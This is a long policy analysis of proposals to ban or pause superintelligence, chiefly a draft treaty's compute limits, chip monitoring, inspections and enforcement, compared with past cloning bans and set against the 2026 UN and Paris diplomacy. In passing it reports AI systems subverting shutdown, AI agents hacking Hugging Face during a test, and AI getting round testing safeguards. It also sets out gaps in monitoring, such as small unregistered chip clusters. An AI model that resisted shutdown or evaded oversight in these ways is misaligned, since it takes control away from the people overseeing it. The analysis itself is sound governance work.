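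Barnett was clearly right about the money. The claim about a police state is less certain, because the calculation assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast under a ban. Much of that progress comes from companies that test ideas on large numbers of chips, and investors would have little reason to fund them if nobody could sell the results. Training the most advanced models also costs far more than $1 million, so for now governments would only need to watch a small number of companies.

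Opponents of a ban can also cite the cloning precedent. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of an open-ended legal restriction that delays advanced AI by more than ten years, partly because the moratoriums on human cloning had become lasting bans that nobody seemed likely to lift. Tegmark finds this record encouraging, but Barnett considered it a warning that a temporary pause might never end and would deprive people of the cures and wealth that AI could bring.

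### Other technologies that societies held back

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies declined to develop, thought Barnett and others were too quick to predict a police state. His main example was American nuclear power. Regulators tightened the rules until new plants became uneconomic, and the country built no new ones from 1978 until 2023, but the rest of the economy kept growing. Somebody who learned in 1978 that this gap was coming might have expected a war or an economic collapse.

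Heninger argued that rules in one country can hold back a whole field, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities and does not easily move abroad. Preventing an invention is therefore easier than preventing other countries from copying one that exists. Opposition from scientists and activists has stopped most research on cooling the planet artificially. Rules and ethical objections have almost ended trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. These pauses have lasted about 50 years at most, so we can learn little from them about a permanent ban.

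Nuclear power is a better precedent for AI than cloning, because it was a working technology with a rich industry behind it. But Americans who gave up new reactors could burn coal and gas instead, and France and China kept building reactors. The AI campaigners believe superintelligence has a similar substitute. Tegmark, Fry and others argue that narrower tools under human control could cure diseases and do most of what people want. Research cloning became much less important once scientists could make stem cells without embryos. A ban on superintelligence would likewise be far easier to keep if ordinary AI tools turned out to be nearly as useful, but companies evidently doubt they will be.

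Biological weapons, also on Heninger's list, are a less comforting case. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspectors, and the strong taboo against these weapons was not enough to make the Soviet Union comply.

Heninger also pointed out that politicians in 2023 had heard many promises about AI and had no particular reason to believe them. Restraint therefore seemed to require little sacrifice. This argument has weakened since then, because the commercial value of AI is now much easier to see. Heninger was also looking for technologies that societies had resisted, so the list shows that resistance is possible but not how often it succeeds.

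### What each proposal would prohibit

Campaigners use the words "ban", "pause" and "moratorium" for quite different things.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support, at the earliest |
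| Sanders's data centre bill, March 2026 | Construction of new data centres | Congress passes AI safeguards |
| Miotti's treaty, June 2026 | Superintelligence, worldwide | No end date given |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Permanent |
| The same bill | Advanced AI development | A new agency has rules in place |

The U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is the bluntest of these proposals but the easiest to enforce, because a building site is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a worldwide halt until development can proceed safely.

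Others worry mainly about AI systems that design their own successors. The host of The Cognitive Revolution signed the 2025 statement to oppose a rush to superintelligence, "especially via recursive self-improvement". Chesterman describes possible laws against systems with unrestricted powers to teach themselves, copy themselves or choose their own goals. A ban on self-improving AI alone would let human researchers carry on, so it might attract more support. But programmers already use AI to write code for new AI systems, and it would be hard to define how much of the work AI could do before the ban applied. Cloning was easier to define because the law could prohibit one visible act, placing the embryo in a womb.

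The definition of superintelligence causes similar problems. The 2025 statement defines it as a system that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, any that someone could easily modify to do so, and any that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some existing models may already meet the "match or exceed" test, particularly if Brockman was right about Astra. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so the wording of the definition could decide whether companies had to destroy products they were already selling. Sanders's office described the ban differently, as covering systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands".

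Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy, debated Tegmark in late 2025. Ball thought that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want, such as one that solved the great problems of mathematics and did a century of science in a decade. In practice, lawmakers might allow the next model and forbid the one after it. Researchers would also have to build at least part of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. Under a ban, only a government-approved group could do this, and Ball thought such a monopoly might be dangerous too.

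Tegmark answered that a law need not define superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system's risks were acceptably small, as drug companies do. After thalidomide caused babies to be born without arms or legs, it would have been foolish to ban only drugs that did the same, so regulators ask for trials that would reveal any serious side effect. British law now treats cloning in much the same way, by describing the embryos doctors may implant and forbidding them to implant any others.

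This is a better design than a list of forbidden systems, but it turns a prohibition into a licensing scheme. Ball objected that aviation regulators set standards for turbine blades and other parts, which engineers understand well, rather than asking manufacturers to prove that a plane will never crash. Nobody understands an AI model that well, so experts might refuse every application for years. That would amount to a ban, which Tegmark would probably not mind. Their argument about law rested on a disagreement about the likelihood of catastrophe. Ball put it at 0.01 per cent, but later said the number was made up on the spot. Tegmark thinks disaster is likely without regulation.

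### Would supporters of one ban accept another?

At the UN, each camp preferred no cloning treaty to the other camp's treaty. Campaigners against superintelligence seem more flexible. Tegmark organised a call for prohibition but would accept licensing. The podcast's host dislikes the idea of an AI regulator modelled on those for drugs but might support one. Sanders and Casar put a permanent ban and a temporary pause in the same bill, much like a 2002 suggestion at the UN to ban reproductive cloning permanently and research cloning for five years.

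Advocates of restricting AI can be flexible because their proposals differ mainly in how much they would stop and for how long. Somebody who wants a permanent ban still gains something from a short pause. The Holy See, by contrast, thought a narrow cloning ban would be worse than none. Hardly anyone thinks a ban on superintelligence would do harm by leaving ordinary chatbots legal.

Some people would still refuse a compromise. Those who expect the next generation of models to escape human control might see a loosely defined ban as false reassurance. Others who favour safety rules oppose a short pause because companies could keep improving their chips during it and then train a much more powerful model all at once.

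The signatories may later face a deeper disagreement over whether superintelligence should ever be built. Bengio wants to make it safe and then, perhaps, build it. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the same statement, called it "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and completely unnecessary. They can work together as long as nobody knows how to control such a system. If scientists announced they had solved that problem, Bengio might drop his objection, but Moore would not. The American bioethics commission of 1997 was divided in the same way over cloning.

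For now, the opponents of any ban matter more than the differences among its supporters, and the campaign could fail even if all its supporters agreed on a text. No government defended reproductive cloning, but rich companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of them, as Cappelletti reported.

### Faith leaders and the "pro-human" campaign

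The Holy See did more than almost anyone to prevent a compromise on cloning, but it has taken a more moderate line on AI. Pope Leo XIV's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a letter on Church teaching published on 25 May, says that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Leo called for prudent adoption of AI, according to the St. Louis Review, and compared an AI future without God to the Tower of Babel. He also wrote that regulation was not enough and that people must ask who holds the power, the American bishops' conference (USCCB) reported in *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026).

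His tone grew more urgent over the following months. In August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). By September the Vatican was calling for binding international rules (The News International, 2026, *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight*). Wysocki (2026) noted in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that the pope had been talking about a pause long before that month's alarm. On a flight home from France on 28 September, he said he was not "in panic mode" but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*).

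On 30 October Leo told AI researchers at a Vatican meeting co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute that the ethical principles were already known but the world lacked institutions to apply them, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and ways to hold developers to account. A government could provide all of these without prohibiting superintelligence, so his position is compatible with either Tegmark's licensing scheme or a ban. The Vatican could not compromise on cloned embryos because it considered making one wrong in itself, but it has no such objection to making an AI model.

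The institute's press release names two evangelical leaders among the signers, Moore and Walter Kim, and one Catholic adviser to the Pope, Paolo Benanti. Kim's language was milder than Moore's. He warned against racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters" and wanted people to use AI to relieve suffering. American evangelicals had already declared in a 2019 statement of principles that no technology should usurp the authority over creation that God gave to humans.

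The press release names no Muslim leader. Muslim and Jewish leaders did join the Vatican in supporting the Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions added their names in Hiroshima in 2024. The Rome Call promotes transparent, fair and accountable AI but does not propose any ban. Ethical AI therefore has visible support from more religions than a prohibition does.

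The campaign's slogan is "pro-human". In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign called Protect What's Human, and conservative, progressive and civil society groups published a joint set of "pro-human" principles. Much like "human dignity" at the UN, the phrase can be used by a pastor, a trade unionist and a computer scientist without any of them having to explain it to the others. It also covers their other complaints about AI, including lost jobs and chatbots that befriend children. Including these complaints widens the coalition but could make a narrow law harder to write, as happened when the cloning declaration came to include paragraphs on genetic engineering and AIDS.

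### Is there an equivalent of the embryo?

Appeals to "dignity" failed in the cloning talks because governments disagreed about whether an embryo has any. The AI debate has no such dispute at present. Everyone in the coalition agrees that the people who might lose their jobs, freedom or lives are human beings, and they differ only about why humans deserve protection. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was adopted in 1948 without settling that kind of disagreement.

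The campaign's supporters are most likely to divide over the moral status of AI systems. Tegmark describes superintelligence as a new species. Leo insists that machines are tools and that the law should not treat them as persons. Chesterman agrees that governments should not grant AI legal personality today but would reconsider if a system ever showed lasting signs of consciousness and empathy. If many people came to believe that some AI systems could suffer, they would see the Sanders bill's provision for destroying AI systems very differently. Scientists, churches and governments might then divide over machines as they did over embryos. But the belief would not necessarily weaken a ban, because it would also be a reason to oppose creating such systems.

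For now, the coalition is more likely to split over foreign policy. Sanders says the United States will have to cooperate with China, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear weapons. Bannon attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September and signed the same statement, but he has spent much of his career attacking international institutions. A nationalist may welcome federal limits on technology companies and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into an American data centre.

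## A draft treaty against superintelligence and how it would be checked

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres and American inspectors into Chinese ones. They wrote it to show how governments could carry out the prohibition demanded in the Statement on Superintelligence a month earlier. They think AI companies are not on course to make superintelligence safe, and that a halt might have to last for decades. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

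Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone else from doing so on its territory. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that, so under the same article anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A developer's intentions would therefore not matter, unlike a scientist's under Congressman Kerns's 2001 compromise on cloning.

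### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council would run the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, which would decide by consensus. They would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would keep registers of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

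The draft treaty gives the United States and China control because they lead the field. By the paper's estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

At the UN, Tuvalu had as many votes on cloning as China. Under this draft, Tuvalu could join and take on the treaty's duties, but the Council could amend the text without its consent. That should make a deal easier to negotiate, but it should also make it harder to persuade countries outside the Council to join. The main inducement is that only members could own AI chips in large numbers.

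The veto also weakens the treaty's surprise inspections. A host country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council approving an inspection, but the United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this clause, gives a host no right to refuse. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Scher (2026), who co-wrote the draft treaty, notes that no country has ever used the Convention's procedure for surprise inspections. The United States and China would have to rely largely on their own intelligence agencies to catch each other cheating, and each would promise not to obstruct the other's satellites and other remote surveillance.

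### The limits on training and on chips

The draft measures training in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia sells for AI work.

| Term in the draft | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may carry out a larger training run |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may put more than this into further training of an existing model |
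| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

A developer who wanted to train a model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the Technical Body all the code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an official whitelist. The Technical Body could exempt some work, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the strict limit.

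People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these models for anyone to download, and no government can recall them. The lower limit on post-training is meant to stop people from substantially improving existing models.

The draft treaty sets its limits low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Other campaigners have chosen very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which set thresholds. One would prohibit training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty. Such wide disagreement among people who all want a limit suggests that nobody knows where the danger begins.

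### A training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP

A training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would take a single H100 about 16 years (5 × 10⁸ seconds) if the chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second during training, as the draft assumes. That rate is half the chip's maximum speed at a low numerical precision. Using more chips shortens the time in proportion.

| H100-equivalents | Time for the run | Must the owner declare the chips? |
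|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 hours | Yes |
| 1,000 | 5.8 days | Yes |
| 100 | 58 days | Yes |
| 16 | 1 year | No |

If a company uses 1,000 chips to train a new model, the draft treaty requires it to keep them in a declared facility. A training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP falls between the monitored and strict limits, so inspectors must approve it and the company must use whitelisted methods. But if the company uses the same 5 × 10²³ FLOP to improve a model it already has, the draft forbids the run because it uses five times the post-training limit. The two runs might use the same chips and much of the same code, so inspectors would have to check whether the training started from scratch.

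A training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the paper's figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, would take 35 days on the same 1,000 chips. The draft treaty would forbid such a run, however careful the company was, unless the Technical Body granted an exemption.

The last row of the table shows a weakness, because the company would need approval for its run but nobody would be monitoring its 16 chips. The authors chose that number partly because 16 chips would take two years to reach the strict limit, which they consider impractical. But the same chips would reach the post-training limit in only 73 days. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small organisation could afford to break that rule. The authors accept that the number may have to come down, perhaps to eight.

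### Registering chips and watching them work

Article V gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips.

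The timetable in an appendix is slower than the treaty allows. Under this timetable, governments would reach clusters of 100 chips by day 100, but clusters of 16 to 100 chips only in the second year. A government that followed it would be in breach of Article V after four months.

Article VI covers new chips, which are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three companies supply the fast memory they need. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, so the paper suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper concedes that China also has a growing chip industry.

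Once chips are located, inspectors must also check how they are used. The treaty lets companies use their chips to run finished models, which is called inference, but not for large-scale training. Article VII provides for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to check that the owner described it honestly. If these methods cannot rule out forbidden training, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

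### How checking a cloning ban would differ

Cloning a child requires a laboratory, eggs and a woman willing to carry the embryo. An ordinary fertility clinic already has most of the equipment, no single company controls the supply of eggs, and keeping a cloned embryo in a dish uses too little electricity to notice. Training a large AI model requires thousands of specialised chips in a building with heavy cooling, and 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. Inspectors therefore have a much better chance of finding forbidden AI work before it is finished than they would with cloning.

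A violation would be harder to detect after training, because a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide, whereas a cloned child's DNA would be evidence. Late discovery is also less serious for cloning, because a court could still punish the doctor and deter others. The Costa Rican draft, which provided for prosecutors but no inspectors, aimed only to do that. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, finding a superintelligence after somebody has built it would be too late.

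In both cloning and AI, permitted and forbidden work look the same up to a point. A narrow cloning ban would have left inspectors to guess what a cloned embryo was for, as Spain complained in 2002. Training also starts with the same chips and similar code whether the AI model is permitted or forbidden, but the draft treaty separates the two by the number of operations used. An inspector has to count those operations but doesn't need to know what the developer hopes to achieve. Embryo research already has a similar rule, the 14-day limit, which lets a regulator count days instead of deciding when an embryo becomes a person.

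The treaty's compute limit is only a proxy for danger. A doctor who implants a cloned embryo has done exactly what a cloning ban is meant to prevent, but a company that trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP has almost certainly not built a superintelligence. A company just under the limit might come closer with a better method. The treaty could therefore punish harmless work and miss dangerous work, and this would probably get worse as methods changed.

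The draft also puts the burden of proof on the company being checked. Under Article VII, a company loses the use of its chips if it cannot prove that its work is permitted, whereas a narrow cloning ban would have let a laboratory keep its embryos unless somebody could prove that it meant to implant them. When the checks cannot show whether work is permitted, the AI draft works much like a comprehensive ban.

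### What inspectors could check now

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, an independent assessment led by the American research organisation RAND. They described six largely separate ways to check how a country uses its chips. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these fairly quickly, but interviews work only if the person cannot lie convincingly, and whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

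The other three rely on security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These could give stronger evidence, but engineers have not yet built or tested many of them. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get round them until research advances much further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand a hostile government would take two to five years to develop, and would rely on inspectors in the meantime.

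Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divided the task into finding existing chips, tracking new ones and preventing misuse of supervised ones. They were fairly confident about the last two, partly because inspectors can always have a machine switched off. The weak point was finding hidden chips, because although very large data centres are hard to conceal, smaller ones look more and more like ordinary buildings.

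The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent of the chips. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

| Task | Possible now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Sales records, satellite images and informants, for large sites | Reliable ways to find small or hidden sites |
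| Tracking new chips | Monitoring at a small number of factories | A shared registry that covers Taiwan and China's own chip industry |
| Seeing what known chips do | Inspectors, cameras and switching chips off | Secure chips, and monitoring devices that both sides trust |
| Detecting forbidden research | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Automated checks of code that reveal nothing else |

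These studies support the draft less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could eventually verify an agreement, but they considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's strict limit, so the conclusion applies to a more permissive treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten did not consider legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

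The field is also small. Koopmanschap helped to write one of the eight proposals in the comparison, and Scher co-wrote another major study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), with 26 others. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called verification possible but "not trivial". That seems fair for large data centres, but it seems to understate the difficulty for clusters of 17 chips.

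### Better algorithms and the ban on research

A limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in just over four years. Someone could then train it in a week on 16 unregistered chips. Progress may also come in jumps. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

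The Technical Body could lower the limits each year as training methods and chips improve, but it would eventually have to monitor people's home computers, which the authors consider wrong even if it is possible. They propose to stop these improvements instead. Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. It prohibits people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned part of this work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

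The paper admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could misuse powers to track researchers and control chips. It argues that the current race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might become unstoppable. None of the cloning bans restricted research nearly this much. They prohibited work with human embryos but left scientists free to improve the technique in monkeys and publish the results.

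Research is also harder to monitor than hardware, because ideas don't need a power supply. Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 possible measures, including audits, interviews and sting operations. The authorities would need to watch perhaps only the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can advance the most powerful systems, and most of them would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Researchers who made a secret discovery would also want large numbers of chips to exploit it, so inspectors who reviewed the code on registered chips could spot an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from.

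But Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half the innovations behind two well-known models with only a handful of chips, too few for anyone to find reliably. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and expects it to get harder as AI systems take over more of the research. A secret project would then need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers and staff to interview.

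This also undermines the draft's assumption, made in August 2025, that controlling training was enough because existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence just by running. By June 2026 Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people ask finished models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

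### Inspections and secrets

Inspectors who can tell what a chip is doing may also learn things its owner wants to hide, including trade secrets, personal data and military plans. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, cited in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), argue that arms control is rare because a country that reveals enough to prove its honesty may also reveal how to defeat it.

Under the draft's safeguards, inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of a training site, and the Technical Body would log access to sensitive data. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Baker and colleagues suggest going further, with devices that both sides have vetted and separate computers that analyse the data and report only whether the owner broke a rule.

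Yet Article X requires the Technical Body to pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, without the right to "filter or withhold" anything. This would reassure each government that the inspectors were not covering for the other. But an American or Chinese company that sought approval for a training run would, in effect, reveal its methods to the other country's intelligence services. The automated checks would solve much of this problem, but engineers have yet to build them. Until they do, companies might rather leave their chips idle than seek approval.

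### Force against countries that stay out

Members could not sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders without special permission, and could pressure outsiders with sanctions and visa bans. If that failed, or if there was no time, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions" against any country or group if credible evidence showed it was building superintelligence. These could include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

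Countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and some of them have nuclear weapons. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and a training run is hardly an armed attack. The evidence would often be poor too. Satellite images may show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

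Scher and colleagues reply that governments already behave this way. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly an American and Israeli operation, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They think written rules would make the threat more credible and abuse less likely. The rules might well restrain a smaller member, but they would hardly restrain the two most powerful ones, because the Council would review each attack by consensus and either country could veto a finding against itself.

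Nobody at the UN proposed bombing cloning clinics, and under Costa Rica's draft, a doctor in a country outside the treaty mainly risked arrest while travelling. The AI draft threatens much harsher consequences because it is based on the belief that one violation anywhere could kill everyone. A government that doubts this has a strong reason to reject the whole treaty, even if it would have accepted the limits on training.

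### How long a halt could last

Gan, an economist, modeled an AI pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader paused, the follower would catch up in 12 months. If both paused, each would keep adding chips, so a country that cheated later could make the same progress faster. After two years of pausing, the follower could catch up in less than six months. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, and would need more thorough and expensive monitoring to deter cheating.

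In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would have no reason to begin the pause. These figures depend on assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months, and are not forecasts. But Gan's argument that growth in computing power makes a long pause unstable is persuasive. An optional clause in Article VI lets the Council cap chip production, and this cap should probably be compulsory.

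Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end a halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

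Scher and colleagues' treaty would have no end date. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving safety problems for several years and agreed on how to control superintelligence. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The United States and China are unlikely to do that if they leave, and nobody could easily force them to.

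Finke proposes a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long, and a member should be able to respond if an outsider started to build one.

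Each plan favors whichever side prefers what happens if no agreement is reached. Under the draft, the limits stay in place unless the United States and China both agree to relax them, so either could extend the halt indefinitely. The comprehensive version of Mexico's 2002 cloning moratorium had the same fault because it set no deadline. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the five years to run out. Finke would prefer to raise the compute limit in stages, which might ease the problem because a cautious government can accept a small increase more readily than the end of the treaty.

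## Governments and frontier AI at the United Nations and in Paris, autumn 2026

The researchers who drafted a treaty against superintelligence in 2025 accepted that governments were unwilling to sign one. Less than a year later, twenty countries jointly called for control over the most powerful AI systems, and the subject took up much of the opening week of the UN General Assembly. The texts that governments signed in autumn 2026 cover testing, common standards and accident reporting, but contain no call for a halt.

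### The Finnish and Norwegian call

By mid-September, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre was contacting other leaders about AI. The week before, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had publicly warned about the speed of AI development, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Støre said that if the heads of three arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in.

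Støre texted Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in," according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. Carney was also discussing AI rules with President Emmanuel Macron of France, whose government had asked the UN Security Council to take up the subject.

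On 21 September Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. Finally, they asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

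The call has no legal force, and a test is mandatory only if a government passes a law that requires it. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the requests as binding safety measures. The last request came closest to a halt, because states that met after a company crossed a threshold could decide to stop further work. But the leaders did not say what such a meeting should do. Støre said that the most advanced models must be developed at a pace that keeps them under control, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), but the leaders left that idea out of the call.

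The call began with the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, plus the European Commission. The Finnish government's list has 22 names because it includes two Finnish leaders and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Press reports and campaigners counted 21 countries, 22 countries or "more than 20". The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

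### Three days at the United Nations

On the day of the Finnish and Norwegian call, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The warning came after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test that summer. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) summarised the week's events for the Future of Life Institute, where he is chief executive.

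Mandatory testing before release would not have prevented that attack, because it happened during a test. A rule would have to apply earlier and set the conditions under which a company may build and run a dangerous model. In the same statement, Aguirre proposed such a rule, under which companies would need one licence before development and another before release. The leaders' call does not include such a rule, although it mentions AI systems that had got round testing safeguards.

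In his farewell address as Secretary-General on 22 September, António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. He could have meant that companies should slow down, or only that safety work should keep up with them. An AI company can endorse the phrase without delaying a product, much as Russia could vote for the cloning declaration without banning research cloning. The same day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

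On 23 September three company heads briefed the Security Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. By Aguirre's account, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing and better disclosure of incidents, which is close to what Støre and Stubb wanted. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each already published a plan for regulation in July. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and an oversight body led by the United States, though they disagreed about the American government's role in it.

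AI companies support an agreement on testing, whereas nobody from a cloning clinic asked the UN for rules in 2002. The companies' support makes an agreement much more likely, but it also suggests that testing would not burden them much. They have said much less in favour of limits on what they may build.

### The White House accord and the Paris declaration

A week after rejecting international rules, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. The accord recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the audit results or can punish a company that breaks its word. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) calls the text "morally binding" and describes the arrangement as self-regulation turned into state policy. Reuters reported that six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors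 by the end of December, which makes the arrangement somewhat stricter.

Macron hosted a larger meeting on 9 November, which about 50 leaders, executives and researchers attended in Paris or by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Four research and civil society groups also signed, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

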